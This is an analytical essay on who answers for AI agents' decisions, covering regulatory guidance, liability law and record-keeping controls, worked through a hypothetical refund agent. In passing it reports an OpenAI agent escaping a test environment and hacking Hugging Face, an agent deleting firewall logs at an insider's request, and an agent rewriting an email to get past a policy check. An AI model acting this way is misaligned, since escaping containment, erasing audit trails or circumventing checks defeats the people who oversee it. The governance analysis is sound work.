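The Financial Stability Board (FSB) sets international standards for financial regulation. On 10 June 2026, it published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI (FSB, 2026), and on 15 October it published the final version. The practices are not binding. According to Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, supervisors are still likely to draw on them because the practices bring together what several major regulators already expect.

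The FSB's draft described scale compression fairly precisely. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes its statement that agents "pose a distinct challenge for human oversight". Staff might not know that an agent has departed from what the firm intended, or they might know but be unable to intervene quickly. A better alarm would help only with the first problem. The FSB also warned that the risks can "materialise at great speed".

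On accountability, Mondaq's summary says firms should allocate clear roles across their business, technology, legal, compliance, risk and audit functions. Even with clear roles, a firm with six functions involved could still have the problem of many hands unless one person has to answer for the outcome.

The FSB had asked respondents whether the draft struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents, according to its consultation page. It then strengthened the advice on agents, citing the responses and financial institutions' growing interest in the technology. In the final version, the FSB calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and advises firms to set "risk-based triggers" for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Policymakers had become more worried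 between the two versions, partly because an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

The FSB also withdrew a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel controls accordingly, explaining that agents "do not reason like humans". The comparison is also weak because the threat of dismissal does not deter an agent. A firm that disciplined agents as if they were employees might easily fail to identify which human employee was accountable.

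In April 2026, US banking regulators excluded agentic AI from their joint guidance on model risk.

### The descriptions compared

| Issuer | Why accountability becomes unclear | How speed or volume appears | Who must answer | Limit on reviewers' workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Many parties, and agents that plan their own steps | A named risk | The deployer and the people overseeing the agent | None, but it suggests tracking overrides and response times |
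| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | System design hides causes | Part of "accountability risks" | Left to each organisation | None |
| Government of Canada | Little explanation | Workload and fatigue | A designated human owner | None, but departments should plan for oversight |
| DTA | Missing governance | Mainly a benefit | A human whom the agency assigns | None in its oversight criteria |
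| DRCF | Several agents involved | Agents "accelerate" risks | The business | None reported |
| FCA | Governance added after launch | Transactions at speed and scale | The firm and its senior managers | None reported |
| FSB | Little explanation reported | Risks emerge "at great speed" | The firm, which allocates roles | None reported |

Each cause in the second column suggests a different remedy. If accountability is unclear because many companies are involved, the deployer needs better contracts. If the system's design hides what caused an outcome, the deployer needs better records. If governance came too late, the deployer should have settled who was in charge before the launch. The refund agent could have all of these problems at once, so an organisation that thoroughly follows only one regulator's advice may still be unable to tell the customer who decided to refuse the kettle claim.

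### Low-risk tasks or wider use

Regulators disagree most sharply about where organisations should use agents at all. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive process instead of automating it. The FSB, by contrast, wants financial institutions to recognise "the risks of not adopting AI", including lost competitiveness and weaker defences against cyber attacks, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

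The FCA is also interested in higher-risk uses. The FCA's *Mills Review* found that one in five UK adults was already open to AI making decisions for them. Demand was strongest where choices felt complex or high-stakes, such as debt advice, pensions and investments. The FCA plans to develop a framework for agents that act on a customer's behalf, covering the agents' identity, the authority the customer has delegated and who is accountable.

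Some of this disagreement is between agencies of the same government. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance, while the FCA is helping firms test agents that make payments. In Australia, the Signals Directorate advised using agents only for low-risk tasks, weeks before the DTA described what agents could do for high-volume public services.

The agencies' different duties probably explain much of the difference in their advice. A cyber security agency is likely to hear when an AI agent leaks a database, but it has less reason to count the customers who never got a cheaper pension. Financial regulators have to consider both. Their advice therefore addresses somewhat different questions, which does not make either group wrong.

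The Five Eyes position is also less strict than its most quoted sentence. The guidance concludes by telling organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which implies that agents may sometimes take them. The FSB, meanwhile, became more cautious about higher-risk uses between June and October. Both now favour limits that vary with the risk, but they still disagree, mainly about how soon an organisation should go beyond the safest tasks.

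Most financial firms do not seem to have given AI agents much autonomy. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA in October 2026, 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The respondents do not represent the whole sector, and firms may overstate how much people really decide, as the case of Cigna's doctors showed.

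The retailer's agent handles customers' addresses and pays out money, so a strict reading of the Five Eyes guidance would rule it out, while an approach like the FSB's would allow it with suitable controls. Both approaches sort tasks mainly by how much harm an action could do, and wrongly refusing one claim for a kettle does very little. The harm comes from refusing 60 valid claims an hour for months, and an organisation that classifies each refusal separately could call the whole operation low-risk.

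### Whether "a human in the loop" scales

One could criticize the new guidance, much as Ben Green criticized earlier oversight policies, for repeating "keep a human in the loop" without explaining how this is possible when an agent makes thousands of decisions an hour.

Not all guidance still expects humans to oversee everything an AI system does. IMDA openly rejects continuous oversight of everything. The FSB's draft advice took account of the limits of human review at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight reaches its limits*. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons reads the FCA as accepting that firms may limit their review to exceptions in less risky circumstances.

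DTA looks more vulnerable to the criticism, because it promises that agents will remain under the "continuous supervision" of authorised staff. But it allows people to be on the loop as well as in the loop, and DTA's *Evaluate* accepts that errors may occur at steps that no human has directly validated. Its staff would therefore supervise the system, for example by watching a dashboard, without checking every decision. They could do this at any volume of decisions, but that doesn't show how many errors they would catch.

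The usual solution is to have people approve only the important actions. Whether this reduces the work depends on how an organisation defines "important". IMDA's examples of irreversible actions that might need approval include making payments and sending communications. The refund agent makes a payment whenever it accepts a claim and presumably sends a message whenever it refuses one, so applying the examples literally would send all 6,000 claims an hour to 20 people who can check 400 in total. The Canadian guide raises the same problem because it calls for a review step whenever an agent sends, spends or updates records. It makes an exception if the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible, but the retailer would have to decide whether refusing a refund qualifies.

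It would be more sensible for a retailer to require staff approval only for claims above a set amount. IMDA mentions such a threshold for payments, and the FSB's draft made a similar suggestion. But even a threshold that seems reasonable given the risk can send staff more claims than they can check. If a tenth of all claims were above it, staff would receive 600 an hour, one and a half times as many as they can check.

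IMDA's most detailed example has the same gap. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Before the launch, it scored each kind of request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review of each step was realistic. According to the criticism, regulators neglect this last question. Dayos let the agent handle 60 percent of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audited a selection every two weeks. An engineer had to approve the agent's work on another 30 percent, and the agent did not handle the remaining 10 percent.

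These proportions are of little use to another organisation unless it also considers its volume. If the refund claims divided in the same way, the retailer's staff would have 1,800 decisions to approve and 600 claims to handle from the beginning each hour. Dayos's method may well have suited Dayos, but at three minutes for each decision or claim, the retailer would need 120 people, six times its staff of 20.

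IMDA also suggests measuring whether reviewers are still paying attention. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and short response times may indicate fatigue, but IMDA sets no thresholds for either. The override rate is as ambiguous as Claude Code's approval rate. Response times are more informative at the extremes, as with Cigna's 1.2-second reviews.

Regulators could ask each organisation to state its own figures for the number of decisions, the time each check takes and the number of people available, and then to show that these figures are compatible. A single maximum workload for every kind of decision would be unreasonable, because a clerk may need three minutes for a broken kettle while a doctor may need an hour for a complicated patient, and a limit that suited both would be too loose to be useful. Managers might also treat a fixed number as a target.

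Canada comes closest by instructing departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need and how to resource it. Its guide does not require a calculation or minimum coverage, so a department could write a vague plan. But if the retailer had planned honestly for checking every refund claim, it would have had to record before the launch that it needed 300 reviewers and had 20.

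## What the law says about who must answer

Suppose the fault with blurred photographs runs for 200 hours and the refund agent wrongly refuses 12,000 customers. The refunds average £40, so the retailer owes £480,000. The retailer sells in the UK, the European Union and California, and it bought the agent from a vendor that built it on another company's model. The customers cannot sue the agent, because software is not a legal person, so someone else has to be legally responsible for the refusals. That could be the company that uses the system, the company that made it or, in a few industries, a named manager.

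### The company that uses the system

The best-known ruling on this question concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid full fare and applied in time, but the airline refused.

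In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This meant showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline was careless in making it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance cost Moffatt money. The tribunal accepted all five points and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

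Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and that the airline was obviously responsible for everything on its website. (Later accounts often attribute the phrase to Air Canada, but it was the tribunal's description of the argument.)

The ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. Within days, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, in a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Air Canada did not supply the contract terms it relied on or explain how the chatbot worked. The tribunal therefore never considered how much testing a careful company would have done, and Moffatt won compensation without learning why the chatbot got the policy wrong.

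California has since prohibited a similar excuse by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Lawyers usually call the statute AB 316, after the bill that created it.

The statute does not create a new right to sue, so a claimant must still prove whatever the underlying claim requires, such as carelessness. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

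A company may therefore be able to make much the same argument in different words. If the refund agent writes to a customer's employer and the customer sues, the retailer cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that no reasonable retailer would have expected such a letter. The retailer and the vendor can also blame each other.

Legislators passed the bill mainly as a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators, found no examples of defendants successfully using the defence. It described the bill as preserving the principle that people are responsible for the harms they cause, however sophisticated their tools.

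### The company that made it

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets rules for claims against the maker of a faulty AI system. It expressly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market before then remain under a directive from 1985.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

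The directive makes these points easier to prove when a system is opaque. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

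The rules also make it harder for companies to pass claims to each other. If the vendor's agent is defective because of the developer's model, both companies can be liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is liable too. If the injured person cannot identify any responsible company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable.

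None of this helps the 12,000 customers, because the directive covers only death, personal injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A missing refund is a purely financial loss. The directive would not have helped PocketOS either, since only natural persons can claim and the deleted database belonged to a business. But if a defective household agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could claim.

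A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter for unpredictable agents, although EU countries may restrict it. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was a software update under its control.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It covered claims based on fault, including claims for financial losses if national law allows them. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with such claims therefore depend on each country's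 ordinary rules of proof.

### A named senior manager

Most liability rules apply only to the company, but the UK's senior managers regime also holds individuals in financial firms responsible. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers insurers and most other firms that the FCA regulates. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must submit a written statement of what that person is responsible for.

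Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can take action against a senior manager if it proves three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but moved the burden to the regulator before that version took effect.

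Under its guidance, the FCA judges whether a manager's steps were reasonable by considering what the manager knew or should have known, how complex the business was, and whether the manager delegated work to someone competent and then kept overseeing it. The FCA is supposed to judge these steps by what was reasonable at the time.

The failed computer migration at TSB, a British bank, shows how this standard can apply to technology from a supplier. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new platform, and many could not use their accounts properly. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks alongside the FCA, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main IT supplier adequately. The case fell under the regime's conduct rules, which also require reasonable steps.

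Suppose a bank used an agent like the refund agent to handle disputed card payments. A senior manager who had tested it on blurred photographs, limited its volume and read the weekly error reports might well avoid punishment even if 12,000 decisions turned out to be wrong. A manager who knew that proper checks needed 300 people, but launched the agent with 20 and no other safeguard, would find it much harder to argue that they had acted reasonably.

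The regime does not apply to the retailer, so the head of refunds answers only to the company. Even at a bank, customers could not use the senior manager's duty to claim compensation. The duty is meant to let regulators punish the manager, and they have brought few such cases.

### The duty to have someone watching

The EU AI Act tries to prevent harm by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, watching for automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it.

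The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents certain risks, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing either article. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

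If a company placed a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies of the same system that the provider sells after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for AI agents, because suppliers often replace the underlying model, but it is unclear which replacements count as significant changes.

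The retailer probably falls outside these duties, since handling refunds for household goods is not a listed area. The letting agency that refused the nurse might be covered if its system judges whether applicants can afford the rent. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's guidelines treat systems as high-risk if they evaluate a person's creditworthiness to determine access to essential services, and count housing among those services.

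Even where Article 26 applies, it sets no minimum number of reviewers or minimum time for each check, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The "necessary support" for a reviewer arguably includes enough colleagues to do the work, but the article does not say so. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to cover Article 26 in its guidelines, which could settle the point.

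### When human involvement is meaningful

Data protection law also covers systems that are not high-risk. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. A company relying on consent or a contract must still let people obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

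The UK used to have almost the same rule, which Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes as largely prohibiting such decisions. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has generally allowed them if the company gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data, remain more tightly restricted.

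Under the UK rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires companies to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. It also lets ministers specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

Regulators had already developed a test for reviewers under the old rules. The ICO summarised it in 2019, drawing on its own guidance and that of the EU's data protection board. Reviewers must not routinely follow the system's recommendation. They must have the authority and competence to reject it, and must weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors.

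The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published as a draft in March, updates the regulator's advice for the new Act. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a recruiter whose AI tool ranks candidates by their interview answers. The recruiter reads all the scores and answers, considers other material such as CVs, and then decides whom to reject, which the ICO considers meaningful involvement.

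The three-minute check at the retailer would probably pass too, if staff can overturn the agent's decision before it takes effect. A 12-second glance would probably fail, but the law sets no minimum time, and a simple case may need only a few seconds. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

Parliament chose a much weaker test for the UK's intelligence services. A decision they make counts as entirely automated only if the process gives a person no "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would still have had that opportunity, so Cigna's 1.2-second reviews could count as human involvement under this test.

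A company might also try to avoid the rules by splitting a decision between two organisations. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used when deciding whether to grant loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, while the lender said that its human employee had made the decision.

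The test gives companies an incentive to say that humans review their decisions. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, points out that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated. If a company adds a meaningful review, the decision falls outside these rules, and people lose the specific right to contest it. This is a reasonable exchange if the review is real, but a company that merely claims to review its decisions can wrongly deny people both the review and the right to contest.

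The 12,000 customers may not have these rights anyway, because losing £40 is probably not a "similarly significant" effect for most people. They could argue that the refusal has a legal effect, but they still have their right to a refund under consumer law. Refusing to rent the nurse a flat is much more likely to qualify.

If the rules did apply and every customer asked for human intervention, the retailer's 20 staff would need 30 hours to review all 12,000 cases. Reviewing these cases is far less work than approving every claim in advance, but it helps only the people who object.

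### Who can sue over the 12,000 refusals

The customers' best claim is under the law on faulty goods, which applies whether or not the retailer uses AI. In the UK, someone who buys a faulty kettle can usually return it within 30 days for a full refund, and EU and Californian law also give buyers remedies. The customer has to show that they bought the kettle, that it was faulty and that they claimed in time. They do not need to prove that the retailer was careless or find out why the agent refused them.

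| Who brings the case | Against whom | What they must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Retailer | A valid claim for a refund | The claim is worth only £40 |
| Customer | Vendor or developer | Usually carelessness and a duty to protect the customer from financial loss | Courts rarely recognise such a duty without a contract or close relationship |
| Retailer | Vendor | The agent did not meet the terms of the contract | The contract may cap the vendor's liability |
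| Consumer regulator | Retailer | The retailer broke consumer law | The regulator has to notice the problem and choose to act |

The retailer can try to recover its losses from the vendor, and the vendor can then try to recover from the developer. Their contracts determine how much each can recover. If one of the retailer's own employees decided how blurred a photograph could be, the vendor has a good defense against the retailer's claim.

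Customers could also bring a claim together, but their chances depend on where they live. EU countries must allow approved organisations to seek compensation on behalf of consumers. In the UK, class actions that include people automatically are allowed mainly in competition cases, so customers would generally need to sign up to a group claim over refunds. In California, the retailer's terms might require individual arbitration. The US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in 2011 in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, which a California couple had brought over a $30.22 charge.

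A regulator can act without waiting for customers to organise. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law, order it to compensate customers, and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. When small losses are spread over thousands of people, this is a much more serious threat to the company than individual lawsuits.

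### Whether existing law is enough

The case for relying on existing law is strongest for customers like these. They have a contract with an identifiable company, which owes them the money whether an employee or an agent refused it. A small claims tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument even though it had little evidence about the technology. If existing principles already produce the right answer, a special law for AI could add cost and confusion. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that AB 316 might prevent defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system.

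Critics reply that a legal right is of little use to someone who cannot prove a breach or afford to enforce it. Moffatt had to pay 125 Canadian dollars in tribunal fees, which the airline later had to reimburse, and waited 15 months from the first flight to the decision. Few customers would go to that trouble over a kettle. If 5 percent of the 12,000 customers pursued their claims, the share that Cigna expected to appeal, the retailer would repay £24,000 and keep £456,000, so lawsuits by individuals would give it little financial reason to find the fault.

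Opacity seems to be a smaller obstacle for these customers than cost. They can win without understanding the agent, although each may assume that their own refusal was an isolated mistake. Opacity matters more to people who have no contract with the deployer and have to prove that the deployer was careless. For example, if a retailer's agent wrongly reported someone to other shops as a fraudster, that person might need to know how the agent reached its conclusion and what testing the retailer had done. The new directive would not cover a purely financial loss, and the proposal that might have made the causal link easier to prove has been withdrawn.

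High volume can also make the law easier to enforce. Here, one fault caused all the refusals, so a regulator or consumer group could prove it once and use the retailer's records, if it has kept them, to find everyone affected. If 12,000 clerks had each misjudged one photograph, a court might have had to examine each mistake separately.

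## Controls that keep a named person answerable

A regulator can identify all 12,000 refused customers only if the retailer has kept adequate records. The head of refunds needs much the same records to explain a single refusal. Naming an owner for each agent is the simplest way to connect its actions to a person, but the name is of little use unless the organisation can show which agent acted, who authorised it and what it did.

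### Named owners

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) argues that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. The term includes corporations, so a company could meet this standard without naming an employee.

The Government of Canada asks for more, including a clearly named role accountable for each agent's outcomes and monitoring, a documented route for escalating problems, and a delegate to cover absences. Departments must also pause, reassign or switch off a departing owner's agents, including personal agents that employees set up for themselves. This rule would have caught the agent that kept chasing late deliveries after its creator changed jobs, if whoever processed the resignation knew the agent existed.

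An agent can also have an owner in name only. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes that companies assign an owner to more than 90 percent of their active AI identities within six months. A company could meet this target by listing the nearest manager as each agent's owner. It would learn more by calling ten of those managers without warning and asking what their agent does and how they would stop it.

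### Agent identities and registries

Software usually proves its identity with a credential, such as a secret key. If the refund agent and a stock-ordering agent share a key, the payment system records them as the same user, and their owners can each blame the other's agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a shared credential can erase the responsible identity even in an otherwise well-run system. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a survey of more than 900 executives and technical staff in which 45.6 percent relied on shared keys when agents connected to each other.

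The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own keys or certificates and listing it in a registry. The organisation should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and deny access to any that are not listed. In Kurtz and Krawiecka's version, the registry also records each agent's owner, purpose, access rights and next review date.

Denying access to unregistered agents matters most, because an employee who forgets to register one soon finds that it doesn't work. But the organisation can deny access only to systems it controls, so the check doesn't apply to an employee who pastes customer emails into an agent on a personal account.

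A separate identity can also mislead investigators. In one of the Five Eyes agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

People outside the organisation cannot see its registry. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with the intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had contained the attack and was reconstructing what the agent did, while OpenAI separately investigated anomalies in one of its own tests. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

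Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, in something the agent will read. An authorised investigator then asks the company hosting the agent's model to search a short period of its logs for the phrase, which reveals the customer account behind the agent. In their tests, the method worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator was not trying to hide. It cannot find an operator who runs a model on their own computers, and the account may identify only a company, which would still need its own registry to find the person.

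### Records of delegation

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, in which the owner gives the agent a particular permission that expires on a set date unless the owner revokes it sooner. The retailer's record might state that on 1 March the head of refunds allowed the refund agent, until 31 May, to refuse claims on orders under £200 for suspected fraud. If a customer later disputes a refusal from April, the retailer can check what the agent was allowed to do at the time. Because the permission expires, someone also has to reconsider it in June.

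*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking agents against the same record that governs employees' authority. Before an agent acts, the system reserves the amount against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit. This would stop 20 copies of the refund agent from each paying out the last £100 of the day's budget.

Delegation is harder to record when agents pass work to other agents. According to *AIP* (2026), the two dominant protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other neither verify a delegating agent's authority nor record the delegation. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no production system can identify who authorised an action once a person's instruction has passed through several agents.

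Several proposals would fix this with cryptographic signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, and it stops matching if anyone alters the signed record. *HDP* (2026), for example, proposes a signed link from each final action back to the person who authorised it. Signing is far from standard practice, however. *HDP* cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one signed its requests.

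Signatures have limits even where companies use them. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares two designs for signing delegations between companies. If only the company receiving the work signs, anyone who steals its key can invent a delegation that the other company never made, so the safer design requires both companies to sign. Neither design can establish that what an agent sent was correct or harmless, and a properly signed message can still contain the words "probable fraud" when the evidence is weak.

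### Logs that the agent cannot alter

The Government of Canada tells departments to log the tools an agent used, the actions it took, the approvals people gave, and the key inputs and outputs. The agent must not be able to change the log. The Five Eyes agencies give the same advice. In their example, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

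Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five questions that an auditor must be able to answer from the records:

1. What happened?
2. In what context did it happen?
3. Did it comply with the rules?
4. Who or what was responsible?
5. Can the auditor trust the evidence?

They also prove a result about the third question. If a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. Suppose the retailer's policy allows a refusal for fraud only if the customer's photograph is at least a 90 percent match with one found online. If the log omits the match score, nobody can tell from it whether the kettle refusal broke the policy.

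This creates a conflict with privacy. Under the Canadian guide, departments should log the type of data an agent passed to a tool, but keep the data itself only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires it. A log entry of "one image" protects the customer but is useless for checking the decision. The retailer could store the photograph separately under restricted access and put a reference to it in the log. Before launch, it should go through its rules and decide what evidence it needs to keep for each one.

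Context is also easy to lose. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, then gets a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the rule.

The weakest logs have no protection against changes. Stronger ones allow only new entries, or link each entry mathematically to the one before, so that altering one breaks the chain. The strongest also carry signatures that an outsider can verify. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking an action before it took effect and recording it in tamper-evident form added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A refund claim involving ten actions would take less than a tenth of a second longer, which is too small a delay to justify leaving the log unprotected.

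An intact log can still be incomplete, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out. Someone might delete an awkward entry and then sign what remains, or the system might never have recorded the event. The retailer can detect some omissions by comparing its log with someone else's records, such as the payment company's list of refunds. That would reveal an unrecorded refund but not an unrecorded refusal. To find unrecorded refusals, the retailer would need to compare the log with the claims it received.

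### Contracts between vendor and deployer

Some of the necessary records may be on the vendor's computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests how companies could divide the work of keeping them. Developers would build the logging, including records of which plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. Deployers would adapt the logging to their use and protect the logs. Whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents would keep the audit trail coherent across companies.

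A contract can make such a division enforceable. The retailer could require the vendor to keep logs for as long as customers can bring claims, supply them within five working days, give notice before changing the model, and name an employee who will answer questions. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that before deployment every party document its obligations and the limits of its power to intervene. The paper calls this document a "responsibility envelope".

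Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks" for long delegation chains. At an agreed point, an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent can't pay compensation, so in practice a company would have to accept the liability, and a small vendor might promise more than it could pay. Stopping to ask for new authority at 6,000 claims an hour could recreate the queue that the retailer bought the agent to avoid.

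The retailer keeps its duty to the customer regardless of its contract with the vendor. The contract helps accountability mainly by giving the head of refunds the right to demand an explanation from the vendor.

### Tracing the kettle refusal

Suppose the retailer has all these records when the customer complains about the kettle. An employee looks up the claim and finds that the refund agent refused it at 14:07, after the vendor's damage-assessment agent reported "probable fraud". Each log entry gives the number of the task that prompted it, a field that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for calls between agents. The employee can therefore trace the claim back to the image search, which had found only a 41 percent match.

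The delegation record shows that the head of refunds allowed the refund agent to refuse claims based on the other agent's reports but did not set a minimum score. The registry still lists the head of refunds as the refund agent's owner. The contract requires the vendor to explain why its agent's report left out the score.

An agent, not a person, judged that a 41 percent match meant fraud, but the records show who let the agents make that judgement. The head of refunds can pay the customer, set a minimum match score and look for other customers whom the agent refused because of weak matches.

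Removing one record at a time shows what each contributes:

| Missing record | What the retailer can still find out | What it cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Current owner | Who granted the permission in March | Who must answer now, if that person has left |
| Separate agent identities | That one of several agents refused the claim | Which agent's instructions and permissions to examine |
| Delegation record | What the agents did and who owns them | Whether anyone had allowed refusals based on another agent's report |
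| Match score | The claim's route through all three agents | How weak the evidence was |
| Vendor's duty to supply records | That the report came from the vendor's agent | Why the report left out the score, if the vendor won't cooperate |

The missing match score may be the most dangerous gap because the trail looks complete without it. An employee who follows that trail to "probable fraud" may well uphold the refusal, whereas a missing owner would alert them to a problem.

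### Proposals to calculate responsibility

Hu and colleagues want records from which an organisation could calculate each party's share of responsibility. They start with a party's causal contribution to a harm:

contribution = chance of the harm as events unfolded − chance of the harm without that party's decisions

Suppose a customer in the kettle owner's position had an 80 percent chance of being wrongly refused, but would have had a 20 percent chance if the vendor's agent had reported match scores. The vendor's contribution is 60 percentage points, which counts only if the vendor could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Responsibility is then proportional to contribution, and any remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring.

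The formula does not determine the size of that remainder. If the vendor contributed 60 points and the retailer 30, the vendor's share must be twice the retailer's. The shares could be 60 and 30 percent, leaving 10 percent for institutions, or 40 and 20 percent, leaving 40 percent. Any probability assigned to what would have happened otherwise is also an estimate, and each company would have a reason to dispute it. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe causal contribution directly.

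Their experiments address the narrower problem of predicting, from the first part of an agent's run, whether it is about to fail. On four sets of test tasks, monitors trained to do this did much better than chance and better than a language model without special training. In simulated customer service, the estimated risk was 0.357 when an agent kept looking up details midway through a conversation, compared with 0.031 when it was greeting customers and checking their identity.

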